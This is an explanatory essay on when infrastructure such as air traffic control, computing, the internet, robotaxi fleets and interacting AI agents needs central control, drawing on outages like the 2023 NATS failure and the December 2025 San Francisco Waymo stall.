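| August 28, 2023 | NATS flight plans | No automatic processing for about six hours | About 2,000 canceled, with over 700,000 passengers affected |
| November 13, 2026 | FAA communications network | Departures stopped for more than four hours | About 12,462 canceled that day, some for other reasons |

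The system that failed in January 2023 distributes notices that pilots must check before takeoff, which warn of hazards such as closed runways. It does not direct planes. Contractors accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronize the main database with a backup. The FAA stopped departures while it made sure the system was working properly.

In the British case, one flight plan stopped the whole system. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, contained two points thousands of miles apart with the same three-letter code. The software mixed them up and could not find where the plane would leave British airspace, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup then processed the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, so NATS had to restrict traffic.

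The November 2026 failure began with a single router in El Dorado, Arkansas. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress. Technicians had failed to install the router in October. On November 13, one of them forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fiber-optic line was making the router hard to configure. The router sent out a flood of messages, which spread through a backup copper line and overwhelmed the network. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centers, on both primary and backup lines.

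The companies involved disagree about the cause. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router and has asked the manufacturer for a software change. The manufacturer says its router worked as the installer had configured it. Hanson adds that the FAA switched off the function responsible on more than 60 similar routers. In 2009, a router misconfigured by one of the contractor's technicians delayed 820 flights.

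The backups gave little protection in these cases because the same faults affected them and the systems they were supposed to replace. In Britain, the backup ran the same software on the same flight plan, much as in AT&T's failure of 1990. In the United States, the flood reached both the main and backup lines. These were common-cause failures, and having one operator run one network made it easier for them to spread across the country.

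A different owner would not necessarily have prevented these failures. NATS was already a commercial company when its system failed. Nav Canada had a problem with pilot notices for about three hours on the same day as the FAA in January 2023, though it did not delay flights. An aviation management expert in CP24's *Flight ground stop in Canada, like the FAA's on Friday, unlikely* (2026) considers a nationwide stop less likely in Canada. The expert may be right, since newer equipment should fail less often, but that difference would come more from investment than from having one operator.

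Central operation also limited the danger because the FAA could order every airport in the country to hold its departures, which left controllers with fewer planes to manage. A power grid cannot pause in this way, and air traffic control can do so only for planes still on the ground. The delays place a heavy burden on airlines and passengers.

### Drones without a single controller

Human controllers could not talk to thousands of small drones over a city, and the United States plans to manage such flights differently. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Operators would mostly fly below 400 feet and rely on private data services to keep their drones apart. The FAA would certify the companies that provide these services, and several could work in the same area.

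Before a flight, an operator would send its planned route and times to its service provider. The provider would check a shared directory for other providers with flights planned nearby and request the details from them. If two plans overlapped, one operator would have to change its route or wait. The delivery companies Wing and Zipline began flying in shared airspace near Dallas under this kind of arrangement in 2024.

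The providers can therefore handle the 100 mixed pairs without putting one controller in charge, if they exchange data reliably and follow the same rule about who gives way. The FAA still sets the standards and certifies the providers, so control over the rules and over who can operate remains central. A mistake in the shared standard could also affect every provider.

It is too early to say whether this would work for airliners. Small drones are slower, usually carry nobody and can often land almost anywhere if the data link fails. They must also avoid crewed aircraft, some of which do not broadcast their position. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) argues that American leadership in autonomous aviation depends on getting this safety architecture right.

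Congress had set a deadline of December 7, 2026, for the final rule. As of December 3, it was still under federal review, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The White House office that reviews regulations had already held it for 143 days by the end of November, according to *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (Gayed, 2026). The final version may differ from the proposal. Until it takes effect, companies need individual FAA permission for these flights.

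Companies that share data still need a rule for allocating the most valuable routes. If a corridor can safely hold ten flights an hour and three companies each want eight, a first-come rule favors whoever files first and may encourage companies to reserve more than they need. Brent Skorup, a legal scholar, proposed in *Auctioning Airspace* (2019) that the government instead auction exclusive rights to air corridors, mainly for air taxis. The United States has auctioned rights to radio spectrum since 1994. A company that bought rights to a corridor would have reason to use it fully or sell the rights to someone who would, and newcomers could buy rights without waiting for an established firm to leave.

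An auction would also make it easier to keep aircraft apart, because one company would direct all the traffic in its corridor. But it could create a local monopoly over a route to a busy airport, and the companies would still need common rules where corridors cross. Police and medical helicopters would also need access. Auctions make the most sense where airspace is scarce, which is not yet true of most low-altitude airspace.

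### What AI does, and who can overrule it

AI in air traffic control mostly supplies advice and forecasts. In 2019, NATS began testing AI at London's Heathrow Airport that used images from cameras around the runway to tell controllers when a landing plane had left the runway, even when cloud blocked the view from the tower. The controller still decided when the next plane could land. NATS has also worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on AI agents that direct traffic in a simulation of English airspace.

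In June 2026, the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for an air traffic AI system called SMART, according to DroneXL's *FAA Awards SMART Air Traffic Contract to Air Space Intelligence* (2026). Palantir and Thales also competed for the contract. The FAA will depend on one supplier for a system meant to serve the whole country, and an error in the system's forecasts could affect many airports at once.

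Under American flight rules, a pilot must follow a controller's instructions except in an emergency or when responding to an alert from the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS), and the pilot in command has final authority over the plane. Under these rules, a planning tool affects a flight only when a person, such as a controller or an airline dispatcher, acts on its output. That person can reject the advice, and usually has time to do so when a plan covers the next few hours, but has much less time when planes are already close together.

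Automation has the most authority in those last seconds. The newest version of the collision-avoidance equipment, ACAS X, uses a method from AI research. Engineers modeled millions of possible encounters, and a computer worked out in advance which instruction would carry the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The results form a fixed table, so regulators could test it before any airline used it. Pilots normally fly the maneuver themselves, but on some Airbus planes the autopilot does it unless the pilot takes over.

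Controllers' right to overrule AI is less useful if they cannot manage the traffic without it. EconoTimes reports that the FAA had 13,164 controllers at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, about 6% fewer than in 2015, while flights rose about 10% between 2015 and 2024. AI could help controllers handle the extra work. But if the FAA used it to schedule more planes than people could safely direct alone, controllers would need a quick way to reduce traffic when the AI failed, such as holding planes on the ground.

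## Why did computing not become a regulated utility?

The telephone, the power grid and air traffic control all came under some form of central control, and in the 1960s many computer scientists expected computing to follow. One of them, John McCarthy, said at MIT in 1961 that computing might someday "be organized as a public utility," like the telephone system. Subscribers would share a very large computer and pay only for the capacity they used. MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) quotes this forecast and argues that cloud computing has fulfilled it. But for roughly two decades in between, computing moved toward small machines that people owned.

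### The computer utility

McCarthy's forecast relied on time-sharing, in which a computer divides its time into very short slices and gives them to users in turn. Each user typed at a terminal, often linked to the computer by telephone line, and seemed to have the whole machine to themselves. A typical IBM mainframe rented for about $30,000 a month in the mid-1960s, so few organizations could afford their own.

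Douglas Parkhill, a researcher at the Mitre Corporation, developed the idea of a computer utility in his 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. He described a public system that would serve many distant users at once and grow without limit as demand rose. He expected it to bring computerized shopping, automatic publishing and a new monetary system. Werbach (2011), in *The Network Utility*, thinks Parkhill's definition sounds exactly like the modern internet. Parkhill considered computing a likely candidate for public utility status, though he also foresaw private systems like those airlines used for reservations.

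In 1967, the economist Manley Irwin asked in the Yale Law Journal whether competition or regulation should govern the new computing industry. Computer companies needed telephone lines to reach their customers, and Irwin saw that the telephone companies could use the FCC's rules to keep them out. To prevent this, the FCC would have to either disclaim authority over any communication incidental to data processing or regulate the computer companies too.

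### Why one large machine looked cheaper

The economic case rested on Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that Herbert Grosch proposed in 1953. It held that a computer's power rises with the square of its price, so a machine that costs ten times as much does a hundred times the work. The cost of q units of computing is then

C(q) = k√q

where k is the cost of one unit. Suppose ten firms each need one unit, and a machine that supplies it costs $1,000 a month. Separately, they pay $10,000. A single machine with ten times the power costs $1,000 × √10, or about $3,160. This cost function meets Joskow's condition for a natural monopoly at any level of demand.

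Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, added that suppliers could not store computing, so they would need enough equipment for the busiest hour. Rival companies would also waste money by each writing the very large programs needed to run the system. Greenberger thought these costs might favor a regulated monopoly, even though competitors could use the existing telephone lines instead of building their own. But he also thought competition would encourage the imagination and hard work needed to create the utility. Without regulation, one or two giant firms would probably dominate anyway.

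Greenberger also pointed out that Grosch's law left out the overhead of time-sharing. Much of a time-sharing computer's work was switching between users, which could multiply the cost of a calculation several times. If sharing tripled the cost in the example, the ten firms would pay about $9,490 in total and save almost nothing.

The evidence for the law was fairly good at first. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) finds economies of scale in computers from 1953 to 1961, but finds later public data too sparse to settle the matter. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, examined nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms and inferred the most efficient size from what firms chose to use. The firms behaved as if large machines offered significant savings, and even the largest available might have been smaller than the most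 efficient size.

Yet most installed computers were small. Firms wanted to control their own machines, and switching systems was expensive. Selwyn concluded that utility status would make sense only if sharing a computer cost less than it saved. The data could not show this, because a manufacturer that benefits from owning a larger computer may not benefit from sharing one with other firms.

### The Computer Inquiries

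Bunker Ramo, which sold stock prices to brokers through terminals in their offices, had already run into the problem Irwin described. In 1964, it developed a version of the service that also let brokers place trades and send messages to one another. AT&T and Western Union refused to supply the lines, arguing that this made Bunker Ramo an unauthorized communications carrier. Bunker Ramo said messages between brokers made up only about 2% of use. Western Union then introduced a nearly identical service, and Bunker Ramo withdrew its version before the FCC could rule.

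Partly because of this dispute, the FCC opened the first of its three Computer Inquiries in 1966. More than sixty organizations sent in over 3,000 pages of comments. According to the FCC's notice, which Gabel quotes, the telephone and telegraph companies argued that regulation should cover either everyone who offered similar services or no one.

In 1971, the FCC decided to keep regulating communications but leave data processing to the market, mainly because data processing was already competitive. More than 800 companies processed other firms' data for a fee, over 5,000 sold spare time on their own computers, and starting a data processing business required little capital.

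This decision also determined who could compete. AT&T had agreed in a 1956 antitrust settlement to offer only regulated communications services, so it could not enter an unregulated market. Other telephone companies could enter only through separate subsidiaries. Werbach explains that if the FCC had classified remote data processing as communications, only regulated carriers could have offered it. The ruling therefore separated business lines, which is one of the seven utility tools, but it protected computing from the telephone utilities rather than making computing a utility.

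The boundary was hard to maintain because telephone networks increasingly ran on computers. The FCC had planned to decide mixed services case by case, but in its second inquiry, in 1980, it instead distinguished "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services, which added computer processing. It later let telephone companies offer enhanced services without a separate subsidiary if they followed other safeguards. Congress wrote similar categories into law in 1996, and in 2005 the FCC dropped the inquiries' requirements for broadband over telephone companies' lines.

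### Small computers end the cost advantage

The computer utility never arrived in the form its supporters expected. Werbach dates the end of the business idea to the recession of 1970–71, but ordinary time-sharing lasted longer. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) finds that it remained a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when personal computers made it obsolete. In 1978, the time-sharing company Tymshare still handled 450,000 sessions a month, according to Quartz.

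In the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009), former executives described how time-sharing declined. Departments of large companies left first because they could buy their own minicomputers. Personal computers then took most of the remaining business. Nick Rawlings, formerly of National CSS, said customers would not pay even five dollars an hour to connect to a word processor or spreadsheet that they could run on their own desks. Ann Hardy of Tymshare said that Grosch's law, which held that larger computers delivered more computing power per dollar, "was repealed."

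One time-sharing company, Interactive Data Corporation, survived because it sold access to its databases. Customers could switch to a cheaper computer, but they still needed the data.

Research from the 1980s helps explain what had happened. Phillip Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law still seemed to hold among computers of the same class, but not between classes. A large mainframe could be a better buy than a small one but a worse buy than a personal computer. Haim Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found no economies of scale at all. In that case, the ten firms would pay $10,000 for their computing whether or not they shared a machine, and any overhead would make sharing more expensive.

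Cheap microprocessors would have weakened the case for central computers under almost any rules, so Werbach probably goes too far in calling the modern personal computer and internet markets a direct result of the FCC's first inquiry. Communications costs were another problem for the computer utility. Baran (1968), in *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility*, reported that they made up more than half the total cost of some planned systems, because telephone networks designed for voices carried data badly.

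But the FCC's decision may have affected how quickly small computers spread. Steve Bickerstaff, a legal scholar whom Werbach cites, argues that AT&T would have fought the personal computer vigorously if it could have. Its resistance to the Carterfone makes this plausible. Parkhill's prediction became outdated within about fifteen years, but a company with an exclusive franchise might have kept that franchise for much longer. Governments considering such a franchise for AI would face the same risk if they relied on current costs.

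### How the internet works without an operator

The internet connected separately owned computers without putting any one body in charge of the traffic. The US government still had a large role in creating it. The Defense Department funded the first network, ARPANET, and the National Science Foundation funded a successor. When the foundation handed the main network over to private companies in the 1990s, it required them to interconnect.

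More than 70,000 separately run networks now make up the internet. They find paths to one another through a common standard, the Border Gateway Protocol:

1. Each network announces to its neighbors which blocks of numerical addresses it can reach.
2. The neighbors decide whether to accept the announcement. If they pass it on, they add their own identification numbers, so that others can see the path.
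3. A network that learns of several routes to the same block chooses one, usually according to its contracts and the length of the path. If one announcement covers a smaller, more specific block, routers follow that one for the addresses inside it.
4. When a link fails, the networks that used it withdraw the route and their neighbors switch to another.

Control of names such as example.org is more centralized, because two people cannot both own the same name. A computer looking for www.example.org first contacts a "root" server to find the directory for .org. That directory points to example.org's own servers, which supply the numerical address. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates the list of endings such as .org, and the US government oversaw this work until 2016. But twelve organizations run the root servers, with copies at more than a thousand sites. Other computers store the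 answers, often for up to two days, so a short failure at the root would not immediately stop most lookups.

The routing system depends heavily on trust, as a failure on February 24, 2008, showed. Pakistan's government had ordered internet companies to block YouTube. At 18:47 UTC, Pakistan Telecom announced a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses, intending to discard its own customers' requests for the site. But the announcement reached PCCW Global, the Hong Kong company that connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, and PCCW passed it on. YouTube had announced those addresses as part of a block of 1,024, so networks around the world used the more specific route and sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan.

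About 80 minutes later, YouTube announced the same 256 addresses and won back some of the traffic. It then announced them as two blocks of 128, though many networks ignore blocks that small. The problem ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes. YouTube and PCCW had contained the failure without orders from a central operator, and most other websites kept working. But the failure lasted more than two hours, and PCCW could have prevented it by checking whether its customer had the right to announce those addresses. As with the unscreened airline bags, YouTube's own precautions could not fully protect it from another company's carelessness.

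Address registries now issue signed records of which network may announce each block of addresses, and many networks reject routes that conflict with them. Each network applies this shared rule for itself. This works partly because the internet is more loosely coupled than the power grid. A computer can resend lost data, whereas the grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. Still, a two-hour delay that only annoyed YouTube's viewers could be dangerous for a hospital or a power plant that relied on the same network.

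### The cloud brings concentration back

Central computing returned in the 2000s as a service delivered over the internet. Nicholas Carr argued in 2005 that computing would become a utility, and he later recalled on his blog, Rough Type, that many large technology companies considered the idea laughable. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, and customers could pay for only what they used, much as McCarthy had predicted. In 2015, Amazon would have reported a quarterly loss without its cloud business.

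The new economies of scale came from running thousands of fairly ordinary computers together in a cloud data center, not from Grosch's law. The data center's owner saves money by buying the computers in bulk and spreading fixed costs across them. Customers also need capacity at different times, so they can share equipment, as Insull's electricity customers did. Software that moves work between machines made this sharing much easier than it had been in the 1960s.

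In MIT Technology Review's example of e-mail for 50 employees in 2011, a company could buy its own server and software for about $3,250, while Microsoft's cloud service cost $6,000 a year. The article still recommended the cloud, because running a server also meant paying for staff, security updates and air-conditioning. It may have dismissed companies' reluctance to give up control too quickly, since Selwyn had already found that this reluctance was a barrier to sharing.

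Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025, Amazon received 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. No government gave them exclusive territories, and they set prices without a utility commission's approval. Computing became concentrated again, this time in cloud infrastructure, without becoming a regulated utility. The networks that carry the data and the devices that people use still have many owners.

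There are also three competing firms, rather than the single supplier that Grosch's law implied. But Werbach argues that a cloud platform can function as a utility even without a monopoly franchise, because so many other businesses depend on it. He wants the FCC to consider rules on interconnection, reliability, data privacy and openness about how the platforms operate. The FCC raised some of these questions, including privacy, in its first Computer Inquiry but left them unresolved once it decided that data processing was competitive.

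## Where is AI already part of tightly coupled infrastructure?

Cloud computing lets one AI model serve many customers at once, including hospitals, banks and other organizations that people depend on. The safety argument for central control also requires that the AI act rather than only advise, and that its errors can spread before a person intervenes. In late 2026, only a few uses clearly meet both conditions.

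| Use | Does AI act or advise? | Can an error spread before someone steps in? |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Mostly advises | Rarely, because staff usually have hours to correct a forecast |
| Air traffic control | Mostly advises | Rarely, except when planes are already close together |
| Hospitals | Mostly advises | Rarely from one patient to another |
| Financial trading | Programs often act | Yes, within seconds |
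| Robotaxis | The car acts | A crash usually stays local, but a fleet-wide stoppage can block streets across a city |
| AI agents in business | Act within set permissions | Sometimes, especially if they deal with other companies' agents |

### Hospitals and financial markets

About 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, for example to flag patients who might get worse. Wrong predictions can harm patients. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used warning tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. But one patient's missed alert does not cause another's, and doctors and nurses can notice the symptoms themselves.

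In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized an AI system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic disease and reports a result that no doctor has to interpret. Each mistake affects one patient, and a later examination may catch it.

Trading is much more tightly coupled, because programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and react to one another's prices. On May 6, 2010, automated selling helped push American share indexes down by 5% to 6% within minutes. Most of the programs followed fixed rules and were not AI in the current sense. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused all trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, which the exchange could do without owning any of the trading firms.

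It is hard to say how much trading AI now does on its own. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms used AI, but only 2% of their uses of it were fully autonomous. The survey also covered tasks such as fraud detection, so the autonomous share in trading could be quite different.

### What a robotaxi decides for itself

Robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers can order, are the clearest case of AI acting in a safety-critical setting. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service. It had 3,000 cars in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

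The car makes its driving decisions on board. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect nearby objects. Software predicts how those objects will move, plans a path, and controls the steering and brakes. A remote driver would often be too slow. A signal from a Waymo car to an American support center typically takes about 0.15 seconds each way. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about 13 feet during the signal's round trip, not counting the person's reaction time.

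The car still depends on its company in several ways:

- Maps: Waymo's cars compare what they sense with a detailed digital map, and the company sets the area and conditions in which they may drive.
- Software updates: All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis*, write that in a sense they all have the same driver. An update can correct a mistake in every car or introduce a new one.
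- Remote assistance: When a car is unsure what to do, it can ask a person at a support center for advice.
- Communications: The car needs a mobile connection to ask for that advice and to receive instructions from the company.

Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can accept or reject the answer. About 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a team based in the United States can move a stopped car.

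Other companies also rely on remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, covers seven American developers of self-driving vehicles, none of which would disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Several said their vehicles usually pull over if they lose contact with those staff. All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this safeguard is not reliable. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

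Waymo's safety record on ordinary trips is encouraging. Smith and Wansley cite a study by Waymo's researchers that found significantly fewer injury crashes than among human drivers in comparable conditions. They question the study's baseline, but not that Waymo had fewer injury crashes. Waymo had driven only about 200 million miles, which was too few to judge fatal crashes, because Americans have about 1.33 fatal collisions per 100 million miles. Crash rates are also little help in judging whether a whole fleet might stop at once.

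### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes.

For the first few hours, the cars generally treated dark signals as four-way stops, as human drivers are supposed to. But the software sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and some cars waited at intersections for an answer, adding to the traffic. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and brought the cars back in stages.

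A small rise in demand can cause this sort of backlog. Suppose 70 remote workers each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but if 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. The last car will wait more than four minutes, and it may block other robotaxis that then need help too.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the city's fleet at 800 to 1,000, so some cars must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Officials also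 said stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

The failure has several compatible explanations. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said that damage to local communications had delayed some answers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that the company may have managed each car as if it were independent. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff needed to free them in the right order.

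Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. Once the fleet was large, they made hundreds of cars depend on the same group of people. Each car could drive on its own, but the fleet was more tightly coupled than it appeared. This fits Perrow's warning that safety features can create new ways to fail.

### What changed afterward

Waymo can now alert all its cars to a regional power cut, so they can cross dark intersections without requesting help. The cars receive central information but each still makes its own decision, which is one way around Perrow's dilemma. This works only if the message reaches the cars, and an earthquake could damage roads, electricity and mobile networks together. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof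 that fleets could handle an earthquake.

California regulators also adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April, parts of which take effect in stages, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave. The state can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area when safety requires it.

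Even after these changes, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during San Francisco's July 4 celebrations. In a letter quoted by ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the controls first responders use to move the cars had not worked as designed. He asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

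In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars drove into an active construction zone. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions, and Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to correct the problem. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective action. Waymo said nobody was hurt near the construction site, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

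Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the country. It had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). One state's order led to a national change because the same software drives the cars everywhere. Within days, Waymo also paused its San Francisco service when cars got stuck on flooded streets. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes the traffic jams.

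A similar failure occurred in China on March 31, 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure," according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The government then reportedly stopped issuing new licenses to any robotaxi company in the country, though Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that it could not immediately confirm this.

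As with the grid and aviation, control of robotaxis tightened after accidents and near misses. California used rule-making and gatekeeping, and gave local officials limited power to direct fleets in an emergency. China reportedly used gatekeeping more broadly. Neither government made robotaxis a public service or put them all under one operator.

### Will one company run all the robotaxis?

Economists and planners predicted a robotaxi monopoly for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Driving toward monopoly*, Wong's 2018 MIT thesis, compares robotaxis with the early telephone and electricity industries and predicts a natural monopoly because of the large upfront investment and the network effects of data. A bigger fleet encounters more unusual situations, which its developers can use to improve the software and attract more riders.

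Bahamonde-Birke, Goletz and Ettema (2020), in *The provision of mobility as a service with autonomous vehicles*, set out the cost argument in detail. A company pays for every mile its cars drive, but passengers pay only for the miles they ride. In simplified form, the cost of each paid mile is

α × m + F ÷ D

where m is the cost of driving a mile, α is the number of miles driven for each paid mile, F is the fixed cost and D is the number of paid miles. A larger company can spread its fixed cost over more miles. Its α should also be lower, because its next passenger is more likely to be near the last one's destination. In September 2025, Waymo's cars in California drove about 44% of their miles without a passenger, according to Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*. That makes α about 1.8.

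Suppose driving a mile costs $0.50, each company has fixed costs of $100 million a year, and passengers want 200 million miles a year. One company with an α of 1.6 would spend $1.30 per paid mile. Two companies that split the market evenly, each with an α of 1.8, would spend $1.90. If demand grew tenfold and nothing else changed, one company would spend $0.85 per paid mile and two would spend $1.00. One company would still be cheaper, but a rival could more easily survive by offering something different.

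Bahamonde-Birke and colleagues also argue that a larger company has lower maintenance costs per mile. But their calculation keeps the number of cars fixed while the miles increase, so the company replaces its cars sooner and has a younger fleet. A company that buys cars in proportion to its miles would not get this saving.

Ordinary ride-hailing companies such as Uber have to pay more to attract additional drivers, which offsets the advantages of size. Robotaxis remove most of this cost, though they still need remote staff and people to retrieve stuck cars.

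Larger fleets also shorten waiting times, but with diminishing returns. If idle cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is roughly half the square root of the area divided by the number of cars. In a city of 25 square miles, with cars traveling at 10 miles an hour, the average wait is three minutes with 25 idle cars, a minute and a half with 100, and 45 seconds with 400. Most riders would probably not choose one company over another to save the 45 seconds gained by going from 100 cars to 400. In a small town with few cars, the difference could matter much more.

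So far, the robotaxi market is concentrated but not a monopoly. Smith and Wansley name Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla as the main American developers, with Waymo well ahead. Several companies are active in China. Waymo also competes with human drivers. In late 2025, it had 22% of the ride-hailing market for trips within San Francisco, and Uber and Lyft had most of the rest. Smith and Wansley worry that robotaxis could become cheap enough to drive these competitors out.

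Their plan starts with keeping the market competitive. Regulators would let any qualified company enter, ban lock-in contracts and make sure riders could reach competing fleets through one service. The last measure works much like interconnection did for the telephone. In the waiting-time example, four companies with 25 idle cars each would each offer a three-minute wait. If one app could call the nearest car from any of them, the wait would fall to a minute and a half, the same as for a single fleet of 100. Uber already supplies passengers to Waymo in some cities, so the app and the cars can belong to different companies.

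Smith and Wansley accept that one company may dominate anyway, in which case they would require fares to be transparent and the same for every rider. This could matter because, as Bahamonde-Birke and colleagues explain, a monopolist that knows everyone's travel habits could charge more for trips people cannot easily avoid, such as commuting. Smith and Wansley would also require companies eventually to have enough cars to meet demand in an emergency, since people who rely on robotaxis may no longer own cars.

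Competition may also improve safety. Smith and Wansley argue that if companies develop their technology independently, it could eventually be possible to combine their different systems as backups for one another.

### When does a fleet need central control?

A robotaxi company has strong commercial reasons to manage its fleet centrally, because it has to send cars to passengers, set fares and schedule charging. Each company can do these tasks for its own fleet, so they do not require a single operator for the whole city.

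In Axios' *How a central control system could keep AV traffic flowing smoothly*, Raphael Gindrat proposed that cities direct every company's self-driving cars, much as air traffic control directs planes. Gindrat was the chief executive of Bestmile, which made fleet-management software and stood to gain from such a system. Gindrat argued mainly that a common platform could ease traffic by pooling passengers and reducing the number of empty cars. A city could also pursue that goal by charging companies to use crowded roads.

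Air traffic control is a poor comparison for car safety. Airliners approach each other so fast that someone has to resolve a conflict minutes ahead, while cars can usually see each other and stop within seconds. If all cars needed instructions from one center, a communications failure could halt every company's fleet, whereas the San Francisco failure stopped only Waymo's.

The better safety reasons for central control apply only in emergencies. Firefighters need to be able to clear a street no matter which companies' cars are on it. If robotaxis from three companies block one another, someone has to decide which moves first. California's emergency closures meet the first need without a permanent central operator, and a similar rule could give local officials authority over such jams.

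### AI agents that deal with other companies' agents

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it plan a task, take actions and respond to the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines what happens when these agents interact across organizations.

Companies were still fairly cautious with AI agents in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues identified two main patterns from consultations with insurers, banks, online marketplaces and startups. Companies used agents internally for work that people or software could check, such as writing code. They also gave agents narrow jobs with customers, such as answering questions from an approved handbook. Few companies deliberately connected agents across parts of the business. The consultations covered only a selection of firms, but they suggest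 most business agents were not yet tightly coupled.

This could change quickly. Some consumers already use agents with much broader freedom, and these agents are starting to use companies' services as customers. A company may have to deal with another party's agent even if it never planned to.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the rules the agents share. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations agree on common rules, perhaps set by a marketplace. In an open environment, no central body governs the agents, although participants may adopt voluntary standards.

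Suppose twenty hospitals use AI agents to order a medicine, and a supplier uses one to quote delivery dates. Stocks run low, so the supplier's agent quotes later dates. Each hospital's agent then orders extra, which makes the supplier's agent quote even later dates. Soon the orders far exceed what patients need, although every agent has followed its instructions.

If one hospital group owned all the agents, including the supplier's, its staff could see the pattern and stop every order. But they would have to notice it in time, and agents can place orders much faster than people can review them.

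If the hospitals used a shared marketplace, it could limit orders, keep a common record and suspend any agent that broke its rules, even though it did not own the agents. But each hospital would have a reason to exaggerate its needs, and the marketplace might not be able to see how the agents reached their decisions.

On the open internet, there might be no one who sees all the orders. A hospital could stop its own agent, but if other hospitals kept stockpiling, it might run out of medicine. This is another case of interdependent security, since the hospitals would all be better off if they stopped together.

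Ordinary ways of managing risk also become harder to apply. Testing each agent separately would probably find nothing wrong. After an incident, investigators would need records from many organizations to work out who was responsible. If the agents had passed tasks to other agents, it might not even be clear which hospital had authorized an order.

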